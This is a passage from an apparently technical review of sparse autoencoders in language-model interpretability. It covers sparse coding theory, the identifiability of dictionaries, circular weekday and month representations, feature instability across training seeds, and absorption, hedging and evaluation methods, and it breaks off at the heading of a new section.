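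This calculation models a code and used no recordings from a brain. It shows that two goals, preserving information and keeping the weights sparse, are enough to produce edge-like filters, but not that the visual cortex pursues those goals. The match with real cells is also approximate. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for the cells. Still, the patterns could be compared with real cells, whereas researchers who train SAEs have no independent list of underlying features to check their dictionaries against.

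In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field studied dictionaries with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, which is also the usual case for SAEs. As with the triangle's three directions, many different sets of weights can then rebuild the same input, so sparsity is used to choose among them.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

For learned features to match underlying features, six things have to hold, at least approximately:

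1. Each underlying feature has one fixed direction in activation space.
2. A single non-negative number gives its strength.
3. The activation vector is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.
4. Few features are active on any one token.
5. The list of features is finite, and short enough for a dictionary to hold.
6. Later layers read these same directions.

Olshausen and Field allowed negative weights, which an SAE's ReLU rules out. This restriction does little harm, because an SAE can use two features pointing in opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, although it then needs two units for one variable.

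The assumption about later layers matters most for choosing a unit, but an SAE's loss doesn't test it, because the loss depends only on activations at one point in the network.

### When is a sparse code unique?

Even when the dictionary is known, if there are more features than dimensions, finding which features are active means solving a system with more unknowns than equations. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, but *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews results showing that the sparsest solution can be unique.

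No vector has two different codes with at most k active features each if every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions, and suppose that two such codes, a and b, give the same vector. Then D(a − b) = 0. The difference a − b has at most 2k nonzero entries, so D(a − b) is a combination of at most 2k directions. Because those directions are independent, every entry of a − b must be zero, so a and b are the same code.

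Here is an example with three directions in two dimensions:

u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose a network represents features as directions in two dimensions, and these include u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). If any two of the directions are independent, codes with one active feature are unique, but codes with two active features would be unique only if any four directions were independent, and two dimensions allow at most two independent directions. The vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both u + w and 1.6u + 0.8v. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that penalizes total feature strength with weight λ would favor u + w, because its penalty is 2λ instead of 2.4λ. If the network had actually combined u and v, the SAE would reconstruct the vector perfectly but use the wrong features.

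Language models have room for many more active features. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the condition could hold for up to 1,152 active features, and the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained for it use at most 320 on average. Random directions would almost certainly satisfy the condition, but learned directions are not random, and checking them is impractical. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that finding the smallest set of dependent directions is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method that works in general. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique codes.

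SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so strict independence isn't enough. If two directions are nearly the same, swapping one for the other changes the result by less than the reconstruction error. Results on noisy data therefore require every small set of directions to be well separated. A standard guarantee for random directions requires n ≥ C k log(m/k), where n is the number of dimensions, k is the number of active features, m is the size of the dictionary, and C is a constant. For the Gemma dictionaries, k log(m/k) is about 550 with 80 active features and 1,740 with 320. With 320, the guarantee no longer applies if C is larger than about 1.3.

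### Recovering the dictionary from data

An SAE has to learn the features' directions as well as their strengths. The data can't determine the order of the features or separate a feature's scale from the length of its direction, so the dictionary can at best be unique up to order and scale.

If only one feature is active at a time, every activation vector lies on a line through the origin, and each line is one feature's direction. With two active features, the vectors fill planes. If the directions u, v and w are independent, the plane containing u and v meets the plane containing u and w along u. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a proof for any number k of active features. If the true dictionary satisfies the independence condition, and the data include k + 1 randomly drawn samples for every possible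 set of k features, then any dictionary that rebuilds the data with k active features is the true one.

With 73,728 features and 80 active at a time, there are about 10^270 possible sets of active features, far more than the billions of vectors on which researchers train SAEs. Meeting Hillar and Sommer's bound is sufficient but not necessary, and experiments suggest that much less data is enough. Features must still occur in varied combinations, because if two always occur together at a constant ratio, no method can distinguish the pair from a single feature.

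Too little variety in the data can also give the wrong dictionary a lower sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has three features for languages (French, German and Italian) and three for kinds of text (recipe, poem and contract). All six directions are perpendicular, and each text activates one feature of each kind at strength 1. A dictionary with these six features needs two active features per text, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine combined features, such as "French recipe", reconstructs the activations equally well with one active feature of strength 1.41. Its penalty is therefore lower, although the network has no such combined variables. If the strengths of language and text type varied independently, the nine features could no longer reconstruct every text's activations.

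Even where the right dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Dictionary learning is typically a non-convex problem, so a training run can settle on a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best. Hillar and Sommer leave open when training is sure to converge. The dictionary that minimizes an SAE's loss may also differ from the true one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only as features become so rare that almost every input has at most one. The proof also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n such directions, or 4,608 in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, far fewer than the dictionaries contain.

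These results all assume that the researcher knows how sparse the data are. In practice, the researcher sets the L0 of an SAE, directly or through the penalty, so a low L0 isn't evidence that the network uses few features at a time. The true number of features is also unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers that case, and its theorem identifies a minimal set of features if the directions are nearly perpendicular and each data point contains few features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what the best dictionary looks like when the data don't come from a sparse list.

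### The shape that an encoder can detect

The SAE's encoder is another obstacle. Olshausen and Field's method searched for the best weights for each image, letting overlapping patterns compete. The encoder instead computes each feature's activation in one step, with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such an encoder is too weak to find the usual solutions to the sparse coding problem, which are the ones the uniqueness theory covers.

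The directions u, v and w show how this can happen. Suppose only one of them is ever active, at any positive strength, so the code is unique. The unit for w must output s whenever the input is s times w, which requires a bias of zero and an encoder vector e with e · w = 1. It must also output zero when the input is a positive multiple of u or v, so e · u and e · v can't be positive. But w = 0.6u + 0.8v, so e · w can't be positive either. No one-step ReLU encoder can therefore recover this code, even though the code is as sparse as possible and the dictionary is known.

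A different encoder, which takes the dot product of the input with each of the three directions and keeps only the largest, gives the right answer at every strength. For w itself, the dot products are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the encoder keeps w. The choice of encoder therefore amounts to an assumption about how features lie in the space.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) makes the general point that the design of an SAE's encoder determines the shape of the region in which a unit can be active. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. A unit that must be among the k largest to be active is active where the input points more in its direction than in most others. A unit can respond to exactly one concept only if the concept occupies a region of the right shape. When two SAE designs find different features in the same model, the difference may therefore come from the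 designs.

### Circles and curves

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that some features are directions. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Finding more linear features does little to confirm the strong version, since the weak one predicts them too. Looking for features that aren't directions is a better test, and the days of the week became the standard example of such a feature. Smith also notes that a network could represent everything linearly and still be hard to understand, because its features need not be meaningful to people.

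In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one number to describe them. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Position on a circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, so the coordinates aren't independent.

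To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups gave similar circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. The circle's two dimensions evidently held the information about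 the day, and no single learned feature held all of it.

It is less clear whether the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were real but never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model predicted a train's departure hour, moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction that separates early from late, and lies outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

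Gupta and colleagues also steered the model around the circle from an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When a prompt divided the model's confidence between two days, the activations stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, by 21 to 27% at an even split, rather than into the gap between the days. The researchers concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states.

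Each weekday looks like a direction from a common centre, with a strength that falls as the prompt makes the day less certain, which fits the SAE picture better than a continuous ring would. The same experiments support the assumption that features add. In web excerpts, activations for a single weekday were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days by nearly the same amount. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

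The fit is still imperfect. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are about 51 degrees apart, far from perpendicular, and each lies between its two neighbours, as w lies between u and v. Within that plane, a one-step ReLU encoder can't isolate a single day at every strength. Gupta and colleagues add that weekdays may be an unusually discrete concept, and that low sensitivity to steering is not yet an established sign of a genuine state. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

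Counting is a more plausible case of a continuous variable. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters on the line. They found that the model represents this count along curves in a low-dimensional space. Families of sparse features divide each curve into sections, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings.

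### Covering a curve with features

The evidence from circles and curves may not rule out features as units, because the counting study suggests that a group of features can cover what a single feature cannot. Neuroscientists similarly treat a cell in the visual cortex as a unit, even though the orientation of an edge varies continuously and each cell prefers one range of angles.

The weakness of this reply is that a curve doesn't fix the number of features. Take a continuous circle of radius 1 and place directions at equal intervals around it. With three or more directions, two neighbouring features can rebuild any point on the circle exactly. The points halfway between two directions need the largest total strength, which is 1/cos(180°/n) for n directions:

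| Number of directions | Largest total strength |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 1.04 |
| 60 | 1.001 |

A larger dictionary can always divide a continuous circle more finely. Each added feature lowers the sparsity penalty a little, so no number of features is the right one. The visual cortex has a definite number of orientation-selective cells, but the number of learned features on a curve depends on how many training happens to place there. If the whole set rotates by a few degrees, it covers the circle just as well, which is one reason two training runs might learn different features.

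Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways in which an SAE could represent a curve well. A small, fixed group of features could span the space that contains the curve, with all of them active at every point, or each feature could respond to its own section of the curve. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found something in between, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features represented each curve, and reconstructing it took far more features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

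This affects what someone can learn from one feature at a time. A feature that covers part of a curve may get a label that misses the variable. The research group T-Tech looked for similar counting in open models in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*. They found features whose activation rises and then falls with position in the line, but automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting. Bhalla and colleagues think that steering with one such feature may fail because it pushes the activations off the curve.

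Bhalla and colleagues propose treating a group of features as the unit. They found groups by fitting a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In their comparison, similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the groups. That might help to explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable circles. But Bhalla and colleagues call their own grouping unreliable and describe it as a workaround.

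Treating groups of features as the units keeps the method usable but weakens the original claim that individual features are the units. A learned feature then resembles one cell in a population code, and researchers need a further analysis, with its own settings, to determine which features belong together.

### Is there a fixed list of features?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the simpler view. They postulate that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, with non-negative strengths and well-separated directions. They then prove that, if the features occur in rich enough combinations, any other exact dictionary must use at least K features on some inputs, and one with fewer than M features must use at least 2K.

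"Rich enough" is a strong condition because it requires every set of K features to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. "This token is Monday" and "this token is Tuesday" never occur together, so a network with both features doesn't satisfy the condition.

Their second theorem has the weaker requirement that, for every two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. It concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature. With a suitable level of sparsity, such a dictionary should recover the most common features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. This prediction would fail if larger dictionaries merely split the features of smaller ones into finer ones, because the original features should then disappear as size increases.

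Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. In hierarchies, such as a continent and its countries, some broad features vanished as dictionaries grew but returned in still larger ones, as the theory predicts.

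These results count against the view that a dictionary's features are arbitrary. But a network could still represent some concepts as continuous variables along curves, even if it has a fixed list for most of them. The results also show only that the dictionaries track something stable in the activations, which could reflect how topics are distributed in text without being what the model computes with.

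### Do later layers read the same directions?

A neat representation may not support a computation. GPT-2 represents days and months as circles, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, which does solve such problems. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle, where the answer lies halfway around. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer with the sum, 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

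The model uses the circle of months to identify the month in the question, but it does the addition with other variables, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that the circle is the unit of computation. These variables are also circular, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12, so the finding doesn't restore the assumption that each feature has one direction. Someone who inferred the algorithm from the shape of the circle of months would have been wrong.

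Interpretability researchers have debated another objection, which applies even if every feature has one direction and one strength. Suppose a model represents a city's population along direction u and its altitude along direction v, and a mention of Quito produces the vector w = 0.6u + 0.8v. Later parts of the model read along u for population, along v for altitude, and along w to recall facts about Quito, and they get 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Adding the three features at these values gives 0.6u + 0.8v + w = 2w, which is twice the actual activation, so no dictionary can contain all three features, give each the value that the model reads, and still add up to the activation.

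An SAE would tend to represent this vector by w alone, since the total strength is then 1 instead of 1.4. The part of the model that compares populations would then seem to have a separate connection to every city. If the dictionary contained only u and v, those connections would be simple, but recalling facts about Quito would have to be described as using a combination of attributes. Real models would have far more than two attributes, which would make either description worse.

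Defenders of dictionaries can answer that only the attributes are basic here, because this model can't represent Quito apart from its population and altitude. A model that had to handle a fictional Quito at sea level would need a separate direction for the city's identity, and one dictionary could then include both that direction and the attributes. But the training data may not contain enough such cases for a model to learn the separation, and the parts that read along w would still exist.

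Researchers don't yet know how often real models share directions in this way. If they often do, a better dictionary for the activations won't help. Researchers would have to start from the weights instead, isolate simple computations, and treat whatever those computations read and write as the features.

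## Does training find one definite set of features?

If a network uses a fixed set of features, different dictionaries trained on its activations should contain the same features. Researchers can check this even though they can't see the underlying features. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, consistency between training runs is a prerequisite for finding the network's own features. It isn't proof, because every run could produce the same wrong features.

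In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good alternatives, a complete set includes everything needed for the explanation, and an atomic set has no units that can be broken into smaller ones. The researchers tested for completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

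### Moving features between dictionaries

A larger dictionary might contain everything in a smaller one and more, or it might divide the same information more finely. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

The basic step is to add one feature from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measure the error again. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel feature. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had this information already, and the combined SAE now counts it twice. For example, suppose an activation is a unit vector d and the smaller SAE reconstructs it perfectly. Adding another feature that contributes d gives 2d, which raises the squared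 error from 0 to 1. A feature that raises the error is called a reconstruction feature, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of joining them.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified the larger SAE's features by their cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as novel if its similarity to every one of those directions was below a threshold, set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The rest were reconstruction features. The researchers linked each of these to all the smaller SAE's features above the threshold, then swapped each linked group together. They chose the thresholds after exploring the data, so the exact split between novel and reconstruction features depends partly on their choice.

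As the SAEs grew from 768 to 12,288 features in four doublings, adding novel features and swapping groups of features both lowered the error on average. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 were novel. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity to it much above 0.3. On inputs that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. The largest SAE, with 98,304 features, probably was too, because the error was still falling at that size.

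Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged them. Incompleteness alone would be a milder problem, since a researcher could keep enlarging the dictionary.

### Features made of other features

Merging lowers the sparsity penalty for the same reason as in the earlier example of French recipes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of equal length, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary of six features uses two to represent a blue square, whereas a dictionary of nine combinations uses only one, at a lower total strength, so the penalty is lower with the nine.

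SAEs that limit the number of active features have a similar bias. If only one feature can be active per input, the nine colour-shape combinations still rebuild every input exactly, while the six separate colour and shape features recover either the colour or the shape and lose half of the squared length. Enlarging the dictionary from six features to nine therefore gives a lower loss but a worse account of the network. The direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so the stitching method used on GPT-2 would link it to both.

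Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

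A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest equivalent from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

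However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A network might also use the whole direction to recall facts about Einstein, just as the network in the Quito example reads one direction for the city and others for its attributes. The experiment shows that features in a large dictionary share parts, and so are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the network computes with those parts.

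### Training again with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested uniqueness more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs of the same size on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up the features of two runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that gives a total of 1.65, compared with 1.0 the other way. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on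 the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this measure, two runs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features when each dictionary had 32,768. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000, two runs shared only 30%. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result, so the matching method doesn't explain the low figures. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of one run's features still had no counterpart in the other eight.

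Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label could tell examples that activated the feature from those that didn't with about 87% accuracy. The feature's assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

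Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It also depended on the design. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. These are their results for dictionaries of 16,384 features:

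| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable design gave the least accurate reconstruction. Training the TopK design for longer reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

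Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. Their figure may be higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because it is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of features above a similarity threshold. If 60% of feature pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, although only 60% of features had a good match.

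The measure can't explain everything, since Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* and report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that the studies may differ in how many features never activate.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Dictionaries vary by chance with the random seed, but training also makes them differ from the underlying features in predictable ways. The mildest example is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and either level of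 detail may be useful.

Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. In another dictionary for the same model, feature 6510 responded to tokens starting with "s" but not to "short", which activated feature 1085 instead. To test whether feature 1085 represented the initial "s" in that case, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best indicates an initial "s". Feature 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's was, but feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually was, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction.

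They then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "s" information, but someone who relied on feature 6510 to detect it would have missed this case.

The cause is the same bias towards fewer active features as in the colour example. Every "short" starts with "s", so a single feature can represent both facts without a second one being active. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular synthetic features and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered the synthetic features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. Training can therefore fail even when the network's code is linear and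 sparse and the dictionary is the right size. The researchers found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but encourages hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Feature Hedging* (2025). A dictionary with no room for a feature can lower its error by mixing some of that feature into a correlated one. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. A dictionary with room for one direction could choose (1, 0), which matches the first feature exactly but misses the second on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.1. The direction (0.96, 0.29) lowers the error to 0.07, although it matches neither feature. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature is active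 on the same inputs as the pure one.

The researchers added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192 features for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new feature responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link stylesheets, lost more of the new feature's direction than any other, so it had apparently been carrying part of the stylesheet feature. Hedging decreased with dictionary size but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so changing the size reduces one error but increases the other.

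### Two explanations from one dictionary

Even a fixed dictionary may not give a single description of an activation. For example, the earlier vector (1.6, 0.8) has two exact codes, u + w and 1.6u + 0.8v, each with two active features. If u, v and w were labeled "French", "recipe" and "menu", the first code would describe the activation as a French menu and the second as a very French recipe.

When two codes fit an activation equally well, a sparsity penalty would break the tie, but a TopK SAE doesn't have one. Another way to break it could be to choose the code that takes fewer bits to write down, which favours strengths that a feature often takes. In practice, the encoder outputs only one code, and the feature labels don't show whether another would have fit equally well.

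### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend learned features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and asked whether the unstable features were missing from other runs or whether other runs had divided the same region of activation space differently. To show how the second could happen, they built synthetic activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds reliably recovered the other 80. A feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs partly recovered the plane itself.

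In GPT-2, a classifier that learned to recognize unstable features in one run did almost as well on other runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of another. The unstable features therefore reflect something common to the runs. However, the overlap in directions is weaker evidence of this than it would be for two-dimensional subspaces, because the unstable features effectively occupied 59 to 65% of the available dimensions (roughly 450 to 500 out of 768), and even random subspaces of that size overlap a good deal.

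Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns.

This limits the harm from instability, because a researcher can train several dictionaries and trust mainly the features that recur. It also means that an unstable feature is not a unit on its own. The reproducible object is a region with hundreds of dimensions, which nobody can label with a word or phrase. Gerasimov and colleagues add that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

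### Designs meant to find better features

Other researchers have tried changing the training method. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which deals with vision models, Thomas Fel and colleagues constrained every decoder direction to be exactly or nearly a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the dictionary near the data. They reported more stable dictionaries with no loss of accuracy.

Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their shared starting point rather than to the archetypal constraint. All the runs had started from the same decoder directions, so the distance between any two was zero before training. When each run was given a different random start, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17. An ordinary SAE with the archetypal starting point was also more stable than the archetypal SAE. These tests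 covered only images of rabbits and one layer of Pythia-160M, so the constraint might help elsewhere. But they show that agreement between runs is weak evidence that training finds the same features unless the runs started from different directions.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search for the best feature strengths for each input, as Olshausen and Field did for images. On synthetic data, this method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. On two vision models and two language models, its decoder directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations were 35.9% more consistent. In the synthetic data, methods that were more consistent between runs also came closer to the true features.

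That correlation is encouraging, but the synthetic features occurred independently, so the data contained none of the hierarchies that cause absorption. Consistency would not have exposed the error in the colour example either. The nine combined features have a lower loss than the six true ones, so a better training method could find the same nine wrong features every time.

Matryoshka SAEs address that kind of error. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If one of the first 2,048 features responded to female names but stopped responding to "Lily" because a later feature covered that name, the smallest dictionary could not represent "Lily" and its reconstruction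 error would rise.

With 40 active features on average, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design, and explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%). This is good evidence that absorption isn't inevitable. But Chanin and colleagues showed that the smallest nested dictionaries are more prone to hedging because they are narrow. Adjusting how much each level counts can balance the two errors, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect this to remove both. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. The researcher also chooses the sizes of the levels, which determine where the general features end and the specific ones begin.

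### Scoring features and choosing a size

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang base their criteria for features on what explanations need. They ask that features serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic items to which an explanation assigns credit. Ideally, features and concepts match one to one. The features should also cover all the concepts, with none unused and only a few active at a time.

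To score a feature on whether it has one meaning, a language model writes an explanation of it. A judge then uses only that explanation to rank three inputs by how strongly they activate the feature, where one has low, one medium and one high activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang report scores separately for features with different levels of dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on an input, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

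Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it. In the median SAE, however, the dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction changed the model's output in much the same way. A count of the dictionary's features may therefore include a single feature of the network twice.

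Zhang and Wang's criteria don't test whether a second training run would give the same features, so two different dictionaries could both get perfect scores. The criteria also depend on a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. The score can therefore show that a dictionary is a good vocabulary for some purpose, but not that it is the one the network uses.

Leask and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they tested only two models and no very large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space. Some of the division is not arbitrary, since half of the features in the GPT-2 TopK dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run, and Peng and colleagues found that most features of a mid-sized dictionary also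 appeared in larger ones.

Accepting the pragmatic view means giving up on a complete list of what a model represents, which some researchers wanted for checking safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. A feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, someone who searched only the second dictionary for the Supreme Court feature might have concluded that Pythia doesn't represent those citations separately.

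## Does changing a feature change behaviour as its label predicts?

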